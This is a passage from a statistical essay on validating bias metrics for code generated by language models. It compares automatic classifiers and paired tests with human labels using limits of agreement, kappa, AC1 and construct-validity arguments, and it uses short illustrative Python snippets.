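Liu and colleagues' classifier does much better than the invented ones. A straight line predicting the automatic score from the human score, fitted to the six totals, has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.7 points. If we treat the annotators as correct, the classifier compresses the scores very little, if at all. The slope is better evidence for the classifier than the correlation of 0.99, because the slope would have been 0.5 for the classifier in the table. Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can also invert the formula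 to correct a score.

### Errors that change from model to model

The straight-line relationship between true and observed bias rates depends on the classifier making errors at the same rate on every model. If its error rates differ between models, it can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of model A's code is biased, and the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on it. The observed rate is 34%. Model B writes 40% biased code, but in an unfamiliar style, so sensitivity falls to 0.6 while specificity is 0.95. Its observed rate is 27%, so model B appears less biased than model A.

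von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found this in machine translation. They took XCOMET, the best metric at WMT in 2023, and estimated the average human rating that went with each XCOMET score, separately for each Chinese–English system. Human ratings there are negative numbers, and closer to zero is better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to −5.2 for the system that people liked best and −10.2 for the one they liked least. So the metric flattered the worst system, which rose from 15th place to 12th.

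To measure the problem, they estimated a single conversion from metric score to human rating for all systems, then compared each system's average human rating with the average the conversion predicted. The prediction errors for the most overrated and most underrated systems differed by 2.8 rating points, while the average human ratings of all 15 systems spanned only about 4.5 points.

The classifier gave CodeGen 350M a Code Bias Score 3.67 points higher than the annotators did, and gave InCoder 6.7B a score 6.18 points lower, so the difference between its scores for the two models is off by almost 10 points. It still ranked them in the same order as the annotators because the annotators' scores were 33 points apart.

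### Measuring the differences directly

Medical researchers ask a similar question when a new instrument might replace an old one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued that correlation was the wrong way to answer it. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large flow meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but the two meters could differ by up to 80 litres a minute on the same person, which is too much for clinical use. Bland and Altman also showed that *r* depends on the range of the sample. It was 0.88 below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 above, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each half of the sample than in the whole.

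Their alternative starts from the difference between the two measurements for each person. The average difference, *d*, is the bias of one method relative to the other (in the statistical sense). The standard deviation of the differences, *s*, shows how much they vary. If the differences are roughly normal and don't depend on the size of the measurement, about 95% of them should lie between the limits of agreement:

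$$d - 1.96s \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.96s$$

Whether those limits are narrow enough is a practical judgement, which Bland and Altman say researchers should ideally make in advance. They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, which makes trends visible. For the classifier with observed rates of 25%, 45% and 65%, the human rate minus the automatic rate goes from −15 to +5 to +25 percentage points, so the plot would show a steep rising line. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones. The plot of differences shows this pattern clearly, but the ordinary scatter plot, with a rank correlation of 0.94, does not.

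The method is now routine in medicine. In the systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, 85% of the studies used it.

For the six totals of Liu and colleagues, human minus automatic, the results are:

- an average difference of 3.0 points
- a standard deviation of 3.7 points
- limits of agreement from about −4.3 to 10.3 points

If these limits held for a new model with an automatic score of 40%, its human score could be anywhere from about 36% to 50%, a range that cannot be inferred from a correlation of 0.99 alone.

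The limits are themselves rough, because there are only six differences. By Bland and Altman's formula for their precision, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.9 to 7.0 points, so the classifier's tendency to score low could be chance. For the upper limit, the interval runs from 3.6 to 17.1. Six points are also too few to tell whether the difference depends on how biased the model is. For the 24 combinations of model and adjective type, the limits widen to about −7 and 14 points. (The 24 differences aren't independent, since each model supplies four, so this is only an approximation.)

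The same figures give a rough idea of which rankings to trust. An error that is the same for every model cancels when we compare two of them, leaving only the variation in the error. If the errors on two models are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the error in the gap between the models has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and 95% of the time it is smaller than about 10 points. So people would almost certainly agree with the classifier's order when it puts two models 20 or 30 points apart, but they could easily reverse a lead of 3 points.

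A high correlation between automatic and human scores supports ranking models whose scores are far apart. It is enough to support the finding that larger models within a family wrote more biased code, since the smallest gap between two sizes was 9 points. Deutsch and colleagues conclude something similar about summarisation. They think that many of the small reported improvements are not real, but that steady gains in the metrics over several years probably do reflect better systems.

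Some recent work on language models as judges reports the differences between scores as well as their correlations. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters. Their Pearson correlations with the human scores were fairly similar (0.28 and 0.34), but one model's scores were 23 points too high on average and the other's were 9.5 points too high. The two models also correlated better with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so agreement between two automatic labellers can't replace a human check. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) applied Bland and Altman's method to relevance judgements of search results. A language model's scores were slightly higher than people's on average (by about 0.28), but the limits of agreement ran from about −2.1 to 1.6, so single judgements could differ widely.

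### Matching totals, mismatched snippets

Even when two totals are identical, the individual labels may differ. GPT-4 has one of the closest matches in the study, with the classifier labeling 54.58% of snippets as biased and the annotators 55.92%. If both figures cover the same snippets, the classifier and the annotators disagree on at least 1.34% of them, the difference between the totals, and agree on at most 98.7%.

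At worst, the overlap is as small as it can be. The annotators passed 44.08% of the snippets, so at most 44.08 of the classifier's 54.58 points can consist of snippets that the annotators passed. The remaining 10.5% of snippets must carry a "biased" label from both. On everything else the two could disagree. In general, if *a* and *h* are the automatic and human percentages,

$$|a+h-100| \;\leq\; \text{agreement} \;\leq\; 100-|a-h|$$

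For GPT-4, the two totals are consistent with any agreement rate from 10.5% to 98.7%. A classifier that flagged 54.58% of the snippets at random would produce the same totals and agree with the annotators on about half of the snippets.

The range of possible agreement is much narrower when bias is rare. For CodeGen 350M, with totals of 9.36% and 5.69%, agreement would be at least 85% even if the classifier and the annotators had never flagged the same snippet. Agreement of 85% is therefore not evidence that the classifier is accurate.

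The true figure for GPT-4 is surely nearer the top of the range, given the classifier's 96% accuracy on its test set. But that accuracy was measured by comparing individual labels on code from other models, and the totals provide no further evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows how much agreement on single items can differ from agreement on aggregates. People and language-model judges rated the same 300 answers for traits such as guardedness. Their ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.60 on single answers. The correlation was 0.78 when the ratings were averaged by model, because averaging removes much of the disagreement over particular answers. For deference, the correlation on single answers was only 0.14.

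## How is agreement on individual snippets measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of snippets to which the classifier and the annotators give the same label. High agreement may mean little when most snippets are unbiased, so we need to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### Cohen's kappa

Write *p*ₒ for raw agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is

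$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa's numerator is the amount by which two labellers' agreement exceeds chance, and its denominator is the largest amount possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

To find *p*ₑ, we assume that each side keeps its own share of "biased" labels but assigns them at random. Here is the invented example from the first section, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

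| | Labeller: biased | Labeller: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: biased | 16 (4.8) | 4 (15.2) | 20 |
| Annotators: not biased | 8 (19.2) | 72 (60.8) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

By chance, the classifier and the human annotators would both label 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of the snippets "biased" and 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8% "not biased", so *p*ₑ is 65.6%. Raw agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65.

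Liu and colleagues didn't report a kappa for their classifier, but their test-set figures give a kappa of 0.92, regardless of how its 31 errors split between missed bias and false alarms. The classifier's 96% accuracy therefore didn't result from one label being common.

### Equal raw agreement, different kappas

Each row below is a two-by-two table for 100 snippets, written on one line. The labeller makes the same 12 errors in both.

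| | Both say biased | Only annotators do | Only labeller does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias common | 44 | 4 | 8 | 44 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Bias rare | 2 | 4 | 8 | 86 | 88% | 0.19 |

Chance agreement is 50% in the top row, where bias is common, and 85% in the bottom row, where it is rare. Twelve disagreements therefore eliminate about a quarter of the possible agreement above chance in the top row and about four-fifths in the bottom row.

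This happens with real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) reanalyzes examiners' ratings of 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them "yes", but kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the data to 27 shared "yes" ratings and 26 shared "no" ratings, still 53 agreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

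Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, and medical statisticians have argued about it since. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it appears when one outcome is very common or a rater strongly favours one outcome.

The low kappa of 0.19 in the "bias rare" row seems fair. The labeller flagged ten snippets as biased, but the annotators agreed with only two of those flags, and it missed four of the six snippets that they considered biased. Nearly all of the 88% agreement comes from snippets in which neither the labeller nor the annotators found bias.

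The better complaint is that kappa can fall when the labeller hasn't become any worse. Take one with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| Share of snippets that are biased | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 |

The labeller's error rates are the same in every row, yet kappa drops by almost half while raw agreement goes up. Kappa describes how a labeller did on a particular set of snippets, so kappas from different models' code can't be compared directly. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* gives the same warning about comparing kappas across studies.

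The 2023 classifier flagged many more snippets from CodeGen 350M, the least biased model in the study, than the annotators did. Kappa on that code could therefore be at most about 0.74, even if the classifier caught everything they flagged. The 0.92 from the test set, where about 40% of the snippets were biased, is too optimistic for this model.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "biased" is twice the number of shared "biased" labels, divided by the total number of "biased" labels from both sides. This is the F1 score used in machine learning. In the example above, agreement is 88% on both labels when bias is common. When bias is rare, it is 25% on "biased" and 93% on "not biased". Unlike kappa alone, the two agreement figures show which label has lower agreement.

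### Gwet's AC1

Other statisticians have tried to repair the chance correction. The statistician Kilem Gwet objected that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) explains, although the aim is to correct only for agreement that arises by chance. His AC1 keeps the form of kappa but uses a different *p*ₑ. If *q* is the average of the two sides' shares of "biased" labels, then

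$$p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

Chance agreement in AC1 is at most 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as one label becomes dominant. In kappa, it grows towards 100% instead. So when bias is rare, almost all the raw agreement counts as above chance under AC1, but very little does under kappa.

The last row of the next table adds a case where the labeller and the annotators each flag 5 of 100 snippets, but never the same ones. The last column gives the Matthews coefficient, explained below.

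| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias common | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bias rare | 88% | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| No shared flags | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.05 |

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern. When all the agreement was on one label, kappa was negative and AC1 stayed close to raw agreement. The labeller found none of the snippets that the annotators considered biased, so for a bias detector the AC1 of 0.89 is stranger than the low kappa, which the paper treats as the paradox.

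AC1 may suit a study of whether two people read a rule the same way, where agreement that a snippet is harmless is informative. It is a poor way to validate a labeller whose job is to find rare cases. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), another common correction, is also poorly suited to validating such a labeller. It fixes chance agreement at 50%, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 and contains no information beyond raw agreement.

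### The Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient comes from research on predicting protein structure, according to *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making*. Treat the annotators as correct, and write TP for biased snippets that the labeller flags, FN for those it misses, FP for unbiased snippets it flags, and TN for those it passes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

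This is Pearson's *r* for labels coded as 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if all the labels match, unlike a correlation between percentages.

Researchers often recommend this coefficient for unbalanced data. For instance, *HARLEY mitigates user bias and facilitates efficient quantification and co-localization analyses* uses it to compare how a program and human users identify bright spots in images of yeast cells, where false candidates are several times more common than real ones. But in the table above, the coefficient falls along with kappa when bias is rare. The two are equal whenever the classifier and the human annotator flag the same number of snippets.

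The two coefficients part ways when one side flags far more than the other. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa can then rank a worse classifier above a better one. Suppose that 10 of 100 snippets are biased:

| | Biased snippets flagged | Unbiased snippets flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
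| Labeller A | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Labeller B | 3 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 87% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Kappa is higher for B, and the Matthews coefficient is higher for A. Which classifier is better depends on the use. A developer who reviews every flagged function by hand would want A, because it misses no biased functions. Someone reporting a Code Bias Score straight from the labels would want B, because the true score is 10% and B gives 9%, while A gives 50%. No coefficient can settle that choice, so a paper should print the four counts and let readers calculate whichever coefficient they need.

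### Several annotators and missing labels

Kappa compares two sets of labels. Studies with more annotators, or in which some people skipped some snippets, can use Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement observed within snippets, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here is a small invented example with three annotators and one missing label:

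| Snippet | Ann | Ben | Caro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | biased | biased | biased |
| 2 | biased | biased | not biased |
| 3 | not biased | not biased | not biased |
| 4 | not biased | not biased | not biased |
| 5 | not biased | not biased | – |

*D*ₒ is the average share of annotator pairs who disagree on a snippet, with each snippet weighted by its number of labels. Two of the three pairs disagree on snippet 2 and none disagree on the others, so *D*ₒ is (3/14) × (2/3) = 0.143. *D*ₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 14 differ. Five labels are "biased" and nine are "not biased", so *D*ₑ is 2 × 5 × 9 / (14 × 13) = 0.495. Alpha is 1 − 0.143/0.495 = 0.71.

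Snippet 5 still counts, with two labels instead of three. Alpha would exclude a snippet with only one label, because there is no pair of labels to compare. Alpha would suit the three votes per snippet that Liu and colleagues collected.

Alpha also has the prevalence problem. When bias is rare, two random labels will usually match, so *D*ₑ is small and a few disagreements lower alpha sharply.

It is fairer to settle the human labels first and then compare the automatic labeller's output with them. Entering the labeller as a fourth annotator and reporting a single alpha would be a mistake, because only three of the six pairs would involve it, and close agreement among the three people could hide its poor performance.

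### What counts as "substantial" agreement?

Papers often translate kappa into words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the bands:

| Kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |

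Landis and Koch acknowledged that the limits in their kappa scale were arbitrary but recommended it as a useful guide. It is a poor guide for bias labels because the rating depends on how common biased code is. A labeller with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has "substantial" agreement with annotators when 20% of the code is biased, but only "fair" agreement when 5% is.

The choice of coefficient can change the agreement rating even more. In the "bias rare" example, kappa is 0.19 ("slight") and AC1 is 0.86, which would be "almost perfect" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying this scale to AC1 because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

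The words also don't distinguish a labeller that misses bias from one that raises false alarms. That distinction is usually more useful for judging whether a score is too low or too high.

### How a test labels a function

Huang and colleagues reported all four confusion-matrix counts when they compared their test with human judgments, which makes theirs the most informative snippet-level check in this literature.

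Here is a simplified function of the kind they test:

```python
def assess_employability(age, education, experience):
    if 30 <= age <= 50 and experience >= 2:
        return "high"
    return "low"
```

Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Parse the function.** A parser turns the code into an abstract syntax tree, an outline of its structure, from which the program reads the function's name and inputs.
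2. **Collect values for each input.** The program takes them from comparisons and assignments in the code, and adds values from functions that models wrote for related prompts. In the paper's own example, the ages are 20, 30, 50 and 60, and the 20 comes from another function.
3. **Build pairs of inputs.** The two inputs in a pair differ in one protected attribute and match in everything else. Four ages make six pairs. With four education levels and three lengths of experience, that gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 tests for age.
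4. **Run the function on each pair.** If any pair produces two different outputs, the function counts as biased with respect to that attribute.

The tests need to cover every combination because bias may show up only in some of them. For example, the function above returns "low" for both a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old with one year of experience, but if they have two years, it returns "low" for one and "high" for the other.

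If the code doesn't run, two people examine it independently, and a senior expert decides when they disagree. Like the test, they check whether a different value of the attribute would change the result, and they ignore other logic errors. Human review was rarely needed; in GPT-4's code, the tests found 470 biased results (counting each function once per attribute), and people found 7 more.

### The check on PaLM-2

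Huang and colleagues checked how reliable the tests were by hand-labelling the functions from one older Google model, PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison. They examined the conditions in each function to see whether a protected attribute affected the result.

| | Test: biased | Test: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: biased | 141 | 12 |
| Annotators: not biased | 0 | 2,185 |

Each item counted is one function checked for one attribute. The counts add up to 2,338, which is seven attributes for each of 334 functions, although the paper's results cover only six. Removing 334 of the unbiased results, which leaves six attributes per function, doesn't change kappa to three decimal places.

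The test compares with a program that always answers "not biased" as follows:

| | Huang and colleagues' test | Always "not biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Kappa | 0.956 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 92.2% | 0% |

Raw agreement makes the useless program look respectable, and AC1 barely penalises it. Kappa and recall show that the test really does find bias.

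Huang and colleagues emphasise the test's precision of 100%, since all 141 of its flags were correct. A perfect result in a sample doesn't prove that the true precision is perfect. If it were 97.4%, a run of 141 correct flags would still happen 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 97.4% to 100%. (This treats the flags as independent, which they aren't quite, since one function can be biased on several attributes.)

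But the perfect precision was close to guaranteed. Whenever the test flags a function, it has found two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute and give different outputs, which counts as bias under the labelling rule. Annotators who apply that rule can disagree with the test only if they make a mistake or if the function behaves erratically, for instance because it uses random numbers. Precision therefore shows little more than that the testing program has no serious bugs, and it does not show whether the rule captures unfairness.

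Recall is more informative, because a test can easily miss bias. Recall was 92.2%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%. Huang and colleagues traced misses to the list of test ages, which stopped at 65. A function that treats people differently if `age > 65` gives the same answer for every age on that list, including 65, so the test misses the bias.

Huang and colleagues then expanded the list with values from three datasets based on US census surveys. This eliminated all 12 misses and raised recall to 100%. However, they measured this on the same functions whose misses had prompted the change, so recall on new code could be lower. The longer list also raised the testing time from 57 seconds to 66 minutes, and they kept the short list as their default.

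As a result, their published scores are probably a little low. For PaLM-2, the scores include 149 biased results. The tests found 141 of these, and people found the other 8 in code that wouldn't run. The scores seem to leave out the 12 biased results that the tests missed, which would raise the total by 8%.

Two of the paper's authors labelled the code independently and then discussed their differences. Their kappas were above 0.9 in all the manual experiments. This suggests they applied the rule consistently, but they knew it as well as anyone could, and the test applied the same rule. Huang and colleagues also show this table only for PaLM-2, the least biased of their five models. By their count, 19% of its functions were biased on at least one attribute, compared with 77% of GPT-4-turbo's. How much bias the tests missed in the other models' code is unknown.

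### The 96% accuracy of FairCoder's check

Du and colleagues write in the main paper that their text search works on a syntax tree, but in the appendix they describe matching keywords with regular expressions (search patterns for text). The program finds each line that mentions a sensitive attribute, extracts the group named there, and reads the number of points from the next line. It then totals the points for each group.

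Taken literally, this procedure could miss simple variations. In the following code, the line after the condition is a comment:

```python
if candidate.gender == "female":
    # encourage diversity
    score += 1
```

A model could also put the points in a lookup table and write the rule on one line. Du and colleagues say they wrote many patterns to cope with different formats, so the real program may well handle such cases. Only comparing its results with human judgments can show how often it fails.

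The comparison used 25 snippets drawn at random from each of eight models, including Llama 3, CodeGemma and GPT-4o. Human evaluators labelled the 200 snippets as biased or not, and the program agreed with them on 96%, or about 192. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 92% to 98%.

Du and colleagues don't report the four counts, the number of evaluators or how well the evaluators agreed with each other. Kappa can't be calculated without the counts, but it would be about 0.9, a good result, if between a quarter and three-quarters of the 200 snippets were biased. If only 8 were biased, a program that never flagged anything would also have scored 96%. Such a low share seems unlikely, since Sun and colleagues later used the same program on the same tasks and found an average bias rate of 64% when models wrote code without reasoning first.

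The more serious gap is whether the eight or so errors were missed bias or false alarms. The scores are too low if all of them were missed bias, and too high if all were false alarms. With 25 snippets per model, the errors could also have been concentrated in one or two models.

Du and colleagues gave the same 200 snippets to GPT-4o, which agreed with people on only 68%. If the snippets were evenly split between biased and unbiased, kappa would be 0.36. If 64% were biased, a program that always answered "biased" would have done almost as well. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the prompt told it to give its verdict before any reasoning. The result is a reason to check any language model used as a labeller, but it doesn't show how well current models would do.

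### Have later studies repeated the check?

Rabbi and colleagues do not report comparing the labels from their tests with human labels. A second researcher checked the task definitions, including the lists of attributes. This check guards against marking the wrong attributes as sensitive, but not against a test that misses bias.

They criticise Liu and colleagues' classifier for false positives, which paired tests largely avoid. Paired tests are more likely to miss bias than to report it falsely. In their journalism example, the bias against transgender people appears only if the test persons have a journalism major, because the function rejects everyone with a communication major. A human check of their method would therefore be most useful on functions that passed the tests.

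Sun and colleagues reuse Du and colleagues' program and report no new human check of its labels on code. They call their bias rate a conservative estimate because the program detects only explicit conditions and can miss proxies. That is plausible, but it assumes few false alarms, and Du and colleagues' 96% doesn't show how many there are.

Sun and colleagues did compare a different set of labels with human judgments. They used GPT-5.1 to decide whether a model's written reasoning was biased, then had people label 216 examples, 54 from each combination of biased or unbiased reasoning with biased or unbiased code. GPT-5.1 had therefore called 108 of the reasoning texts biased and 108 unbiased. Its accuracy against the human labels was 81.94%, and its F1 score was 84.71%.

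Only one table fits those figures, with the annotators confirming all 108 "biased" verdicts and rejecting 39 of the 108 "unbiased" ones. Kappa is 0.64, which is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but every error was biased reasoning classified as unbiased. This affects the study's finding that unbiased reasoning can still lead to biased code, because the annotators judged more than a third of the "unbiased" reasoning in the sample to be biased.

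## Can classifier and annotators agree and still measure the wrong thing?

A classifier and its annotators can agree because they apply the same rule, even if that rule is a poor guide to bias. Liu and colleagues asked their annotators whether a snippet contained a "valid demographic", meaning a real group that fits the dimension in the prompt, such as "Muslim" for religion. They trained the classifier to make the same judgment, and it matched the annotators on 96% of the test snippets. But the name "Code Bias Score" suggests that the metric measures whether code treats people unfairly. The annotators never judged unfairness, so agreement with them can't show whether the code is unfair.

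### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct. A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct it is meant to measure. Researchers have to argue for construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate standard to compare the measure with.

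Human judgement is often an inadequate standard for checking a measure. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychologist counts dots in a drawing test as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl thought that counting dots might be just as good a sign as straightening blotters. If the dot counts and the ratings agree, they have something in common, but other evidence is needed to show that it is rigidity.

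Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to research on fair algorithms. They list seven aspects of construct validity, four of which are especially useful for a bias score:

- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole concept, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: does it correlate with other measures of the same concept that researchers have already validated?
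- Discriminant validity: does it also pick up things that it shouldn't?
- Predictive validity: does it predict other things that ought to go with the concept?

One of their examples is a type of program that US health providers used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and used those costs as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one of these programs were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed this, because the predictions could have been perfectly accurate.

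Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree and warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Two scores for the risk of reoffending will probably correlate if both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but the correlation won't show that arrests are a good stand-in.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI poses the same difficulties as measurement in the social sciences. They separate four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), observes that machine learning researchers seem to "jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments". Liu and colleagues wrote an explicit definition, which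 requires that the code use a group "in a discriminative way", but their instrument, the question they asked annotators, omits that condition.

### A word list might do as well

The annotators' question is so narrow that a very simple program could answer it:

```python
def is_biased(dimension, compared_value):
    return compared_value.lower() in VALID_GROUPS[dimension]
```

Here `compared_value` is the text that the snippet checks people against, such as "Hispanic", and `VALID_GROUPS` holds a list of words for each dimension. Liu and colleagues have already published much of what the program needs. Their supplement lists the valid demographics from one CodeGen model, and the list has fewer than 90 entries, 29 of them occupations.

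On that model's code, the program should match the annotators in almost every case. For other models, someone would have to add missing words and write a separate rule for ages given as numbers. Liu and colleagues don't report a word-list baseline, so the claim that one would match BERT's 96% is only a guess, but it would be easy to test because their data are public.

If a list of 90 words matched the annotators as well as BERT does, then a classifier could reach 96% agreement just by checking for the words that count, without any understanding of prejudice. If the list did much worse, BERT must have learned something subtler, perhaps which words the annotators accepted as relevant to a dimension. Even that would be part of the rule about naming groups, and it would not show whether naming a group does any harm.

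### The defence: the prompts are already insulting

Liu and colleagues can reasonably reply that their prompts already contain the insult, since they ask for "disgusting" or "filthy" people, and the model's completion only determines whether that insult is attached to a group. If the model completes `find_disgusting_people(people, religion)` by checking for "Muslim", the result is prejudiced whatever else the code does, so annotators don't need to weigh the harm case by case. On this view, a word list would detect prejudice perfectly well, as long as it ran only on answers to these prompts.

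The reply is convincing for the insults, which make up a large part of the dataset, but weaker for other adjectives. "Poor", "lonely", "tired" and "sick" describe misfortunes, and under the rule a function that finds poor people by checking for "unemployed" would count as biased. "Aground" and "imaginary" are hard to read as judgements of people. As for compliments, according to the supplement, code that picks out White people as sporty "is suspected of white supremacy", which is a more speculative charge than the one against the "disgusting" examples.

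The defence also makes the rule depend on the prompts. A classifier that learned the rule from these snippets has not been shown that a group's name can be harmless in other code.

### What else might the score pick up?

The adjectives allow a rough test of discriminant validity. If the score measured hostility, compliments should produce lower scores than insults, but they mostly don't. For InCoder 6.7B, the annotators marked 37.33% of the code as biased with the negative adjectives from RoBERTa and 37.35% with the positive ones. For Codex, the figures were 84.80% and 84.38%. CodeGen 2.7B scored higher with the positive adjectives (50.69%) than with the negative ones (39.08%).

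Liu and colleagues count flattery as bias too, so equal scores don't contradict their definition. But the scores also fit a simpler explanation, that a model fills in a real group whenever the prompt's pattern calls for one. The two example functions check for "weak" cars and "red" apples, and a competent programmer continuing the series would put in a real value. The supplement's two examples of acceptable code check whether a person's ethnicity is "ethnicity" or "sick", which would match nobody in ordinary data, so a model can lower its score by writing code that doesn't work.

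The supplement nearly makes this point in a single sentence, which credits CodeGen with "strong code understanding ability" for producing demographics that fit each dimension and also treats those demographics as evidence of prejudice.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a standard check of whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its own construct better than outcomes related to another one. There is no principled threshold for how much better. By that test, the 0.88 correlation between human bias scores and coding skill in the 2023 study is uncomfortably high, although GPT-4, a more capable model than Codex, had a much lower bias score. A more direct check would use prompts that don't involve people, such as `find_cheap_houses(houses, colour)`. If a model filled in a colour about as often as it filled in a religion, much of its CBS could be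 pattern completion.

The score also leaves out which group the model names, and that may be where the prejudice shows. In the supplement's examples for ethnicity, "White" is the most common answer for all four of the positive adjectives but for only two of the eight negative ones. For "awful" and "jealous", it is "Black". There are only ten answers per adjective, so this is weak evidence, but it looks more like a stereotype than the bare fact that the model named someone. The CBS would be the same if the model had picked the groups at random. (The UnFairness Score does compare groups, but it is unvalidated.)

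There is little evidence on predictive validity. A useful test would check whether models with a high CBS also write more unfair code for hiring or insurance, but GPT-4 is the only model that both Liu et al. and Huang et al. scored, and one model can't show a relationship. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a bias measure for search engines, says it cannot properly discuss predictive validity without a user study.

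The rule that output should not change with a protected attribute has slightly more support. Huang and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues both tested versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM-2 code model on different tasks, and in both studies GPT-3.5-turbo had the higher score for age, gender, education and race. This modest agreement is better evidence that the ranking is stable than that the rule measures unfairness, because both groups applied the same rule.

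### Four snippets, three rules

Here are four short functions. The first and third are simplified from Liu and colleagues' supplement, and the others are invented.

```python
def find_sporty_people(people, ethnicity):
    return [p for p in people if p[ethnicity] == "White"]

def can_get_licence(age, passed_test):
    return age >= 18 and passed_test

def find_sick_people(people, ethnicity):
    return [p for p in people if p[ethnicity] == "ethnicity"]

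def shortlist(applicants):
    return [a for a in applicants if a["postcode"] in PREFERRED]
```

The last column gives a plausible expert verdict on whether the code treats people differently without justification.

| Snippet | Names a group | Output changes with a protected attribute | Unjustified treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sporty" people are White | biased | biased | biased |
| No licence under 18 | biased, if an age range counts as a group | biased | not biased |
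| Repeats the word "ethnicity" | not biased | not biased | not biased |
| Hires by postcode | not biased | not biased | biased, if postcode stands in for ethnicity |

The first two rules give the same label to every snippet, so Cohen's kappa between them is 1. Each matches the expert on only two of the four snippets, and kappa with the expert is 0. Yet all three columns give a CBS of 50%, so someone who saw only the first two would have no reason to suspect a problem. The snippets were chosen to make the first two rules disagree with the expert, and real code would show less extreme figures.

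Researchers can repair the licence case by listing exceptions, as Rabbi and colleagues do, but the postcode case is harder. A test that changes a person's ethnicity and leaves the postcode alone will find no difference, and Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses discrimination by proxy. Huang and colleagues treat region as protected, so they might catch this example, but not one that used a surname or a school. An expert would need to know who lives in which postcode and whether the job requires living nearby, and the code contains neither fact.

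### Relabelling the 2023 snippets

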